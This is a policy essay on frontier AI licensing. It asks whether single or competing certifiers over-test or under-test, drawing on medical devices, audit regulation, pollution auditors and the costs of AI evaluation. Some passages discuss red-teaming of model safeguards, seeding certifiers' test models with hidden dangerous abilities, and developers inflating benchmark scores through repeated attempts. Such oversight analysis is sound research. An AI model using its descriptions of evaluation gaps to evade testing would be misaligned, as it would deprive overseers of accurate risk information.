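American medical research offers some evidence on replacing many bodies with one. Ethics boards at hospitals and universities review studies on people before the studies begin. A trial at fifty hospitals could once need approval from fifty boards, all reading the same plan. Since January 2018, the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, has required most of the multi-site American studies it funds to use a single board. A wider federal rule took effect in January 2020.

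In 2001, the National Cancer Institute set up a central board to review its large cancer trials and let hospitals decide whether to use it. Wagner and colleagues (2010) surveyed staff at hospitals that used the central board and at hospitals that used their own. Reviews were about 34 days faster with the central board, and research staff spent about six hours less on each one. The saving came to $717 per initial review. But the board cost about $161,000 a month to run, roughly $55,000 a month more than it saved. Wagner and colleagues thought the savings would have been larger if hospitals had used the board as intended.

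The study did not measure the quality of the reviews, because review quality has no standard definition, so it cannot show whether local boards had been catching problems that a central board would miss. Hospitals also joined by choice, and the more efficient ones may have been more likely to join. Finally, every board was judging the same plan by much the same rules, which is when a merger removes the most duplication. Merging an agency that tests for cyberattacks with one that tests for biological weapons would remove much less.

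### Certifiers that compete for customers

If developers can choose their certifier, the danger is too little testing. If the law treats certificates from three organisations as equally valid, a developer in a hurry will pick the one that requires the least, and a certifier can win its rivals' customers by dropping a test. In the permit model, this competition drives the burden to zero. If certifiers ended up approving everything, the benefit of a second opinion would also disappear. The average value per model would fall to $3.9bn if the harm is $50bn and to $0.9bn if it is $200bn.

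A government can limit this competition by setting a minimum list of tests. Certifiers then compete on fees, speed and skill, which may make each test cheaper without shortening the list. But if officials put a pointless test on the list, every certifier has to run it, and the developer can't avoid it by choosing a different one.

A profit-seeking certifier without rivals may not test much. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, models a certifier that can discover the quality of sellers' goods and decides how much to reveal to buyers. Under a range of conditions, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether a good meets a minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

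In a simple example, the values of goods to buyers are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and buyers can't tell the goods apart. The certifier gives its label to any good whose seller pays. Buyers will pay $50, the average value, for a labelled good and assume that an unlabelled one is worthless. Every seller is therefore willing to pay almost $50 for a label that conveys no information. If the certifier revealed exact quality instead, only sellers whose goods were worth more than the fee would pay. The most profitable fee would still be $50, but half the sellers would refuse to pay it, so the certifier's income would fall by half.

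Lizzeri's result counts against the claim that a sole certifier over-tests. The monopoly profits because sellers need its label, and the label requires hardly any testing. Similarly, in the model in Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024), the certifier's most profitable design leaves some sellers uninformed about their own goods and buyers only partly informed. Some real certifiers also reveal little. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which gives products a pass or fail, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, whereas its mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact figures.

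Unlike the certifier in Lizzeri's model, a public licensing body doesn't depend on profit, and much of its work protects people who neither make nor buy the product. Lizzeri's model is also about what a certifier reveals, so a licensing body could test an AI model exhaustively and publish only a yes or no. Still, his result suggests that having no rivals is not enough to make a certifier over-test. The motive has to come from elsewhere, such as fear of blame or the fact that developers pay for the tests.

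Lizzeri also finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, which seems to conflict with the worry that they will compete by asking for less. The result depends largely on who uses the certificate. Certifiers gain by being informative when buyers pay more for goods with informative certificates, but they gain by being lenient when developers mainly want to satisfy a law that accepts all certificates equally. A bank that buys an AI agent cares whether it will leak customers' data, and may prefer one that a strict certifier has checked. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for evidence that the same model can't help a stranger make a pathogen. Buyers are therefore least likely to push certifiers to be strict about the catastrophic risks that governments most want to control.

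### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Medical devices allow a comparison between a sole regulator and competing certifiers. In the United States, only the FDA can approve a new high-risk device. In Europe, manufacturers choose among government-authorised private certifiers called notified bodies. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 devices that had recently won European approval. Only seven also had FDA approval, and the gap between the European and US approvals was three to seven years.

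The gap could mean that the FDA asked for too much or that the notified bodies asked for too little. Hwang and colleagues (2016, *BMJ*) studied new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that had won European approval between 2005 and 2010. Of those approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for other differences, they put the risk for the Europe-first devices at 2.9 times that of the others. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* also reports this association and notes how little outsiders can check, quoting an e-mail in which a notified body says the clinical data are commercially sensitive.

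Alerts and recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, because they also depend on how carefully people report problems. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that manufacturers' safety notices in Britain rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years. Manufacturers may also have taken their weaker devices to Europe first because they expected the FDA to refuse them.

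Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated how much testing of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery, would bring the greatest total benefit. In their model, testing reduces the risk of using an inferior stent but raises manufacturers' costs and delays new products. They could not distinguish the American requirements from this optimum, and they found that Europe would gain from more testing. Their summary for the London School of Economics puts the gain at 3% to 7%, with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European rules required.

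This is strong evidence against a general rule that sole regulators over-test, since the FDA asked for far more testing than its European counterparts and appears to have been about right. But it comes from one kind of device, and the estimates have changed a good deal. In a working paper with the same title, Grennan and Town (2015) had estimated Europe's gain from more testing at 20%. The trade magazine MD+DI pointed out that their early results applied mainly to second-generation devices and left out compliance with manufacturing quality rules.

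The two systems also had different laws. American law required evidence that a high-risk device was effective, while the old European rules required only that it be safe and perform as the manufacturer intended. A single European agency applying those rules might have asked for as little evidence as the notified bodies did. The FDA also requires little evidence for many devices. *From Registry to Reality* describes a common route to the American market in which a manufacturer only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Even on the strictest route, only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded trials.

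Grennan and Town found that European patients also benefited from American testing. If the FDA had required no more testing than European certifiers did, welfare in Europe would have been 6.4% lower. Test results are useful to people who didn't pay for them, so a regulator may leave the expense to other countries. If every regulator does this, there will be too little testing everywhere. The same could happen with frontier AI, though secret results would do little to help other countries. If the NSA tests a model with classified benchmarks and shares nothing, the European Commission has to run its own tests or do without.

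### Overlapping duties for frontier developers

Frontier developers already face several authorities. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state laws and the European rules share four main duties. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version of it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks, though the details differ.

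| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Mandatory | Expected under the code of practice, with exceptions |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
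| Deadline if there is an imminent threat to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in CSIS's comparison |

The European rules also cover more models. Their strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations of training computation, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and the AI Office can add smaller models. The two states also exempt developers with annual revenue below $500m. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimates placing three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the European and American thresholds. The American laws concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, while the European code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

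Much of this overlap is less of a burden than one might expect from the number of laws. If an agent causes a serious cybersecurity breach that every authority requires the developer to report, but that doesn't threaten life, the developer has three days to report it in New York, five in the European Union and fifteen in California and Illinois. It can investigate once, plan for the earliest deadline and file several reports. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from the Illinois audit. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard. If they do, their burden will be closer to that of the strictest law, plus the expense of extra filings, than to the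 sum of all the laws' burdens.

The permit model fits these duties poorly because none of the three states requires developers to get consent before releasing a model. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey considers the states' transparency requirements the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Filing four sets of reports may be tiresome, but it is unlikely to make a developer abandon a model worth billions.

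A federal licence would reduce the burden only if it replaced some of the existing duties. KPMG (2026) notes that federal policy may override some state laws, and that it is unclear whether the states' option to defer to federal rules would protect them. If a licence were added to the state duties, developers would face a veto in addition to their current duties. A federal licence would also leave the European Commission's powers unchanged. If Europe later required prior consent too, a developer that needed both markets would face two vetoes, and the total burden in the permit model would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

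An international body might reduce the testing burden if it persuaded governments to accept each other's tests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency to harmonise and monitor national regimes. Under this proposal, national regulators could eventually decide on each release, and could require more tests if the results did not show that a model was acceptably safe. Countries without a certified regime would be unable to import advanced chips. Developers could still face a veto in each country, so the savings would have to come from shared tests. A national regulator afraid of losing its certification might also add tests to look strict.

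### Licensed private regulators

Some proposals try to keep the benefits of choice without letting standards fall. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

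A market of this kind should discourage pointless tests, since a certifier that dropped them could charge less. But the government must be able to tell whether a certifier has dropped a pointless test or a useful one to win customers. It can compare outcomes for common harms, such as car accidents, but a clean record is weak evidence that a certifier can prevent rare catastrophes. In the worked example, a careful certifier lets through 4 dangerous models for every 1,000 it reviews, and one that approves everything lets through 20. After 50 reviews, there is an 82% chance that the careful certifier has let through no dangerous models, and a 36% chance that the one that approves everything has let through none. The government might do better to test certifiers directly, for example by giving them a model with a hidden dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it.

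Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, makes a similar proposal in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The government would license private auditors, which others call independent verification organisations, to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks and how they govern AI research done by AI systems. Certification could be mandatory or rewarded with protection from lawsuits or access to government contracts. Ball argues that private bodies could pay technical experts more than government can, obtain computing power faster and win acceptance abroad more easily. He discloses an affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay. A draft federal bill contains a similar scheme.

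Ball accepts as legitimate the criticism that these auditors would only be holding developers to rules the developers had written themselves. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the leading developers are currently best placed to write good ones. After a few years inside the companies, the auditors might know enough to write a common standard. While developers write the rules, the auditors are unlikely to over-test, because they would have no list of their own to extend, but a developer could lighten its audit by promising less. The risk of over-testing would increase once the auditors began to write the standard, especially if they also sold the tests.

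Developers would have a real choice only if the government divided the work so that each risk had two or more auditors. In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball imagines one body for cyber risks, another for biological risks and a third for the internal governance of self-improving AI. If developers needed a certificate from all three, each body would have a veto, and the scheme would be joint consent under private ownership. The specialists would, however, duplicate little of each other's work. Ball would let national-security agencies keep testing models for the threats they understand best, so a developer might also have to deal with the NSA.

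An earlier version of Ball's plan was voluntary. It would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, all that certifier's clients would lose this protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits. It could instead make certifiers put up money that they would lose if their work proved negligent, which would punish the certifier without punishing its clients.

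The small number of customers may be the hardest problem for any of these markets. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concentrate on five to ten companies. A certifier with three clients can hardly afford to lose one by being strict. Demand may also be too low to support several certifiers, since each needs rare experts and secure facilities. If only one survives for each risk, developers will again have no choice of certifier.

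## Professional norms among evaluators

A developer that cannot choose its evaluator may still face a reasonable list of tests if evaluators regard pointless testing as bad work. A professional norm is a standard of good work that members of an occupation enforce on each other, for instance by criticising a colleague's report, declining to work with her or, in an organised profession, expelling her. By contrast, the state enforces legal rules, and employers create incentives through pay and promotion. For example, a statistician who reports only the results her client likes may break no law and may earn a bonus, but other statisticians will trust her less.

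### Why norms could work in either direction

One view is that professional norms limit over-testing. Experts tend to look down on uninformative tests, and people with the same training share a rough sense of how much evidence is enough. Evaluators who share these norms would object if an official asked for a fifth cyber test that measured the same thing as the other four.

The opposite view is that professional norms increase over-testing. Colleagues, inspectors or a court may later review an expert's work, and they are more likely to criticise her for omitting a test than for adding one, so it is safer for her to add tests.

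Doctors order unnecessary tests, and their profession has tried to discourage them. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists in fields with a high risk of lawsuits, and 59% said they often ordered more tests than their patients needed. In 2012, American medical societies began publishing Choosing Wisely, a set of lists of tests and treatments that doctors should question. Rosenberg and colleagues (2015) found that scans for uncomplicated headaches then fell from 14.9% to 13.4% of patients, but most of the other practices they studied did not become less common despite this advice.

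The earlier invented example shows how strong a norm against pointless tests would have to be. A model that has passed one test has about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, and a second test would catch 80% of the dangerous models that the first missed. Suppose an evaluator would lose $3m in future earnings if she cleared a model that later caused a disaster. The second test is worth about $10,000 to her. It could cost everyone else $320m and, if the disaster would do $50bn of harm, it has no value to the release decision. The norm would stop her only if she expected running the test to lose her more than $10,000 in work or standing. If her colleagues noticed only one pointless test in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $100,000.

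### Audits of internal controls

Auditors had a norm about when to stop testing long before anyone evaluated AI models. They call an error in a company's accounts material if it could change the judgement of a reasonable investor. They plan their work to find material errors and ignore smaller ones, and they test samples of transactions instead of all of them. This norm is close to the rule that a test has value only if it could change a decision.

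Congress put that norm under pressure with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 required managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a second signature on large payments. An outside auditor had to report on the controls too. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that writes audit standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Until then the profession had largely written its own standards, and firms had reviewed each other's work.

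The PCAOB issued its first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, in March 2004. Auditors had to look for any weakness with a "more than remote" chance of letting a material error through. They also had to get the principal evidence for their opinion from their own work and give a separate opinion on the managers' assessment.

The audits were much more expensive than officials or companies had expected. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, estimated an average cost of $91,000 a year per company, not counting auditors' fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies in early 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36m, made up of $1.30m for auditors' fees, $1.72m for outside consultants and software, and $1.34m for the companies' own staff. The gap between the two figures overstates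 the SEC's error, because the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of $5bn, while the SEC's estimate also covered small companies. But companies in the association's survey the previous summer had also underestimated the cost, expecting to pay $3.14m, more than a quarter below the 2005 figure.

Companies complained that auditors were testing trivial controls because they were afraid of the PCAOB's inspectors. The fear was understandable, since Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed in 2002. In May 2005 the SEC's staff agreed that companies and auditors had tested too many controls, and blamed a failure to start from the risks. The PCAOB reached a similar conclusion that November, after inspecting first-year audits. Auditors had often put as much effort into low-risk areas as into high-risk ones, and had redone work by the company's own staff that they could have relied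 on. The PCAOB also pointed to the tight timetable and a shortage of people experienced in such audits.

The PCAOB later concluded that some auditors and companies had searched for weaknesses that the standard did not ask them to find, because they had misread the phrase "more than remote". In accounting, the phrase already meant at least a reasonable possibility, but they had taken it to mean something much less likely. Fear may have motivated the additional work, but audit firms could also charge for it.

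### What happened after the standard changed

In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, which required auditors to start with the parts of the accounts where a material error was most likely and test only the controls that mattered there. It also dropped the separate opinion on the managers' assessment, let auditors rely more on others' work and on what they had learned in earlier years, and changed the likelihood threshold from "more than remote" to "reasonable possibility".

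The SEC's staff reported in 2009 that the average total cost for companies subject to the audits had fallen from $2.87m to $2.33m, or 19%, after the reform. The new standard probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A survey by the consultancy CRA International for the largest audit firms had found that costs fell by about 44% at larger companies and 31% at smaller ones between the first and second years, when the old standard still applied. By then, companies had fixed and documented their controls, and auditors had learned which tests they could skip. Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010) offer better evidence that the new standard improved the audits. They found that audit fees matched clients' fraud risk more closely under the new standard than under the old one.

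Inspectors then began to find too little testing. The PCAOB reported in 2012 that in 46 of the 309 audits examined in its 2010 inspections, or 15%, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. The figure rose to 22% the following year. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that audit firms that inspectors criticised more went on to charge higher fees and report more bad controls, including at companies whose accounts did turn out to be wrong. At least some of the work prompted by inspections was therefore useful.

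Even a wasteful testing regime may be better than none. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied small companies that Congress had exempted from having an auditor report on their internal controls. They estimated that these companies saved $388m in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 but lost $719m in earnings because some of them failed to disclose and fix weaknesses in those controls. The second figure is much less certain because the researchers had to estimate which companies had undisclosed weaknesses.

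This history somewhat supports the view that experts who expect second-guessing will over-test. Auditors belonged to a mature profession with a clear idea of how much testing was enough, yet they over-tested within a year of getting a new inspector. Companies could choose among several audit firms, but every firm worked to the same standard and expected the same inspectors, so a company gained little by switching. AI developers would be in much the same position if a licensing body let them choose from a list of approved evaluators.

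In 2006 the PCAOB told its inspectors to consider whether audits of controls were efficient, but the failures it describes in its public reports are audits with too little evidence. An audit firm therefore risks more by omitting a test than by running a useless one. However, having a single standard-setter made over-testing easier to correct. The PCAOB could compare files from every large firm, and it replaced a bad standard for the whole country in about three years.

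### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Evaluators can also do far too little, and the way they are chosen and paid affects this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half stayed in the ordinary system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

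- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

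Some audit firms worked in both systems during the same period and reported more honestly in the new one. Their conduct therefore depended heavily on who paid and checked them, not just on their character. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes together. It also did not measure over-testing, because it did not examine the number of measurements.

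Still, the design suggests how a licensing body could avoid the PCAOB's difficulty. Back-checks can expose readings that are too high or too low, so auditors do not gain by skewing them either way. A similar check on AI evaluators could repeat a sample of their work to see whether they missed a danger and whether the tests they ran could have changed their conclusion. A fixed fee per review would also remove the financial reason to add tests, but it would give evaluators a reason to skimp, so the back-checks would have to catch inadequate testing.

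### Who evaluates frontier models

The people who test frontier models work for government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, and a growing number of companies. Some specialise, such as SecureBio, which assesses whether models could help someone cause biological harm and has tested several before release.

Most of these evaluators have had too little time and access to over-test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer could buy, developers seldom let them reassess a system after an update, and their contract terms were usually secret. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the British institute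 had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators' access has since begun to widen. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like privileges. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that disputes over publishing the findings have already started. It also lists several new state laws on evaluators. California will designate independent verification organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, although developers need not use one. The state will also require AI auditors to register by 2029.

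### The standards evaluators have published

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The evaluator must have enough technical access to assess what it is testing, its pay must not depend on the result, and it must disclose conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the developer. People who own shares in a developer, or whose close relatives do, should not evaluate it. SecureBio has published its own principles, which build on this standard.

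The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or supplement the work of a developer's internal teams "where appropriate". That wording gives the developer a lot of discretion, whereas the evaluators' standard is mainly meant to stop developers from controlling the terms of an assessment.

Government institutes have concentrated on method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance on good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. Under this guidance, evaluators should decide why they are running a test before they run it, define exactly what they are measuring and explain how the chosen tasks measure it. They should also use enough questions for a statistically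 useful answer and compare the automatic marking with human judgement on a sample. The guidance does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents or studies of whether a model helps people do harm, which would be central to any licensing decision.

Kalkar and colleagues go further on reporting and want evaluators to link each report's conclusions to the evidence, explain uncertainty and conflicting results, and say what they could not test. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. This could reduce over-testing, because evaluators who can report inconclusive evidence have less reason to keep testing until they reach a firm answer. But if a licensing body treated an inconclusive report as a refusal, the developer would probably have to pay for more tests.

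### Levels of assurance

An evaluator can also stop testing without misleading anyone if she states how much confidence her work supports. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. At the lower levels, the auditor mostly trusts what the company tells her, while at the highest she could detect a determined attempt to deceive her.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost |
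|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, and a little internal information | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, safety documents, past incidents and staff | $1m or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any decision or process in the company | Several million dollars a year |
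| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and buildings, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe these cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The figures don't account for release delays. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

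The levels begin to set a norm for how much scrutiny is enough. Brundage and colleagues say that a lower level may be appropriate when a mistaken audit would do less damage, because greater confidence would not be worth the added burden. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest giving evaluators limited access for a minor update and full access for a model far more capable than earlier ones.

But neither paper gives an official a firm reason to stop at a particular level. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open which level each kind of frontier system needs. An official who fears blame will be tempted to choose the highest practicable level, and that level will rise if research makes AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible. Several of the paper's many authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but their organisations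 could gain from a larger market for assessments.

Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both take the PCAOB as a model for supervising AI auditors. Under Kalkar et al.'s plan, an oversight body would review a sample of evaluations, and an evaluator whose conclusions lacked support might have to do more testing at its own expense. This resembles the inspections that audit firms feared. But the oversight body would also judge in advance whether an evaluator's requests for information were proportionate to the risk, a restraint that the first audit standard lacked in practice. How well this worked would depend on whether the body's officials were also afraid of approving too little.

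### When evaluators depend on developers

Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator's reliance on the developers it assesses makes its results less useful to everyone else. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored it in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating a market in which language models played the developers, a regulator and investors, while fixed rules governed the customers. In one version, the evaluator was a company that sold developers extra attempts at its benchmarks and early information about how it would score new ones. Each developer could make up to ten attempts a round and keep the best score.

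Dave and colleagues compared this version with an ordinary evaluator in two pairs of runs. In both pairs, selling attempts slightly widened the gap between published scores and how well the models served customers, by 0.011 and 0.008 on the simulation's scale. The market also became slightly less concentrated, whereas it had become more concentrated in 30 runs that used fixed rules instead of language models. Dave and colleagues call this reversal suggestive and do not claim to have established either effect. Two pairs of runs are far too few to predict what would happen in a real market, and the simulation did not include a regulator that approves models before release.

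The mechanism doesn't depend on the simulation. If a model's score varies randomly between attempts, following a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. Dave and colleagues cite Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. An evaluator paid per test could run more tests yet produce less information, whereas concerns about capture usually focus on too little scrutiny.

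This risk would be lower if the developers who pay for evaluations did not choose the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, much as in the Gujarat experiment. But if the administrator paid by the test or by the hour, evaluators would still gain from a longer list of tests.

### Whether evaluators know when to stop

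Evaluators have begun to agree on how to start a test, but not on when they have done enough testing. In its guidance, the international network advises them to weigh thoroughness against cost, and says that whether versions of tests that use less computing power count as good practice is an open research question. Participants at a meeting described by UK AISI, the British institute, also listed what evaluators should prioritise with limited money, people and time as an unresolved question. The American standards agency NIST has proposed a general standard for testing AI, but because methods are changing so quickly, it does not expect its draft to prescribe particular ones.

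Part of the difficulty is technical. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator has to search for the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance, which is called elicitation. If the model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt. There is always another prompt she could have tried, and a colleague can always ask why she didn't. A financial auditor can estimate how much a larger sample would add, but evaluators have no comparable estimate for another week of elicitation.

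The nearest thing to a norm for when to stop testing is a plan written in advance. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record, before testing begins, the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need. Evaluators would then have to document and justify every later change, and report exploratory tests separately from planned ones. They could still add tests to be safe, but explaining each one would take extra work. The plan itself could still include too many tests.

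### A small field and its links to the laboratories

Professional norms survive only if people who understand the work can see and criticise it. Frontier evaluation's small size helps, because evaluators know each other and would soon notice if a colleague padded her reports. But classified benchmarks would hide much of a licensing body's work from other evaluators, who cannot object to a pointless test they never learn about.

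Kalkar and colleagues see a danger in evaluators' closeness to developers. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. People who think alike may agree easily on how much testing is enough, but their tests may also miss the same risks.

Staff movement between evaluators and developers could increase or reduce the number of tests. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient, but she may also want to impress future colleagues with an ingenious new test. Someone who has come from a developer is more likely to know which tests are useless, but outsiders may not trust her judgment. She might then require a few more tests to prove her independence.

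This distrust already affects appointments. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead the Commerce Department's testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, but they acknowledge that strict rules could exclude too many of the few qualified people. They suggest that recent laboratory employees could do narrow technical work on an audit that somebody else leads.

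Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want to make evaluation a profession. They propose stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators do not treat the work as a step towards a job at a frontier company. People who expect to stay in a field for decades have more reason to care what their colleagues think of them, which should strengthen any professional norm. But the auditors who over-tested in 2004 already had long careers, professional exams and a code of ethics, so making evaluation a profession would not be enough by itself to prevent over-testing.

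The content of the training would also matter. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a credential for evaluators and tests of their competence, some hidden in routine work so that evaluators can't tell them from real cases. Forensic laboratories already use similar exercises. An examiner could include cases in which the evidence is already sufficient and mark down candidates who ask for more. The international network's guidance is a modest start. It tells evaluators to check, before using a benchmark, whether it is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them.

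## What tests and delay cost frontier developers

Evaluators who cannot agree on when to stop testing need at least a rough idea of what one more test costs. Published figures suggest that running tests on a frontier model is cheap by the standards of the largest developers, but waiting for the results can cost them far more.

### What a developer pays for

A developer under review pays for computing power, skilled staff, people to compare the model with, secure access for outsiders, and paperwork.

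Computing for ordinary benchmarks costs little. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, on 21,730 runs of AI agents for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis told TechCrunch that year that it had spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 model on seven popular benchmarks. Tests for dangerous capabilities cost more because evaluators set longer tasks, allow many attempts and keep searching for better prompts. Even so, a review that used a hundred times as much computing power as the leaderboard study would cost about $4m. These figures reflect the prices that outside customers pay, and a developer can run its own model for less.

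Skilled staff probably cost more than computing power. Anthropic says in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government testers, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before its release in June 2026. At an assumed $500 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $2.5m. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before the launch, Anthropic also moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Losing their other work was a real cost, but much of that cost came from building the safeguards rather than testing them.

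Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66m a year, and by the end of 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models in about two years. If it had spent its whole budget on those evaluations, each would have cost about £4.4m, or nearly $6m. The real figure must be much lower, because the institute also does research and gives grants.

Some tests require people, as well as models, to attempt the tasks. METR collected 563 human attempts for *HCAST* (2025), totalling more than 1,500 hours, to measure how long the tasks take a skilled person. At an assumed $150 an hour, that work would cost about $225,000. Longer tasks would cost more. If each attempt took a month, it would cost about $24,000 at the same rate, and three attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $1.4m. Evaluators can reuse these results for later models, so a single body could spread the cost over many reviews.

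Developers cannot reuse a trial of whether a model helps novices for a new model, because the trial tests a specific model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A body with 30 days to reach a decision could not run such a trial.

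The cost of an outside evaluation depends on how much the evaluators may see. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimated that an audit at the lowest of their four levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000. If Illinois's annual audits resemble that level, they will cost a large developer very little. Classified tests would burden a developer without cleared staff mainly through delay, because a security clearance can take months. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advise developers to work out which staff they need for such tests and to obtain clearances for them. Anthropic has also promised the American government early access to its models, technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators and a "significant" amount of computing power, without giving figures for any of these.

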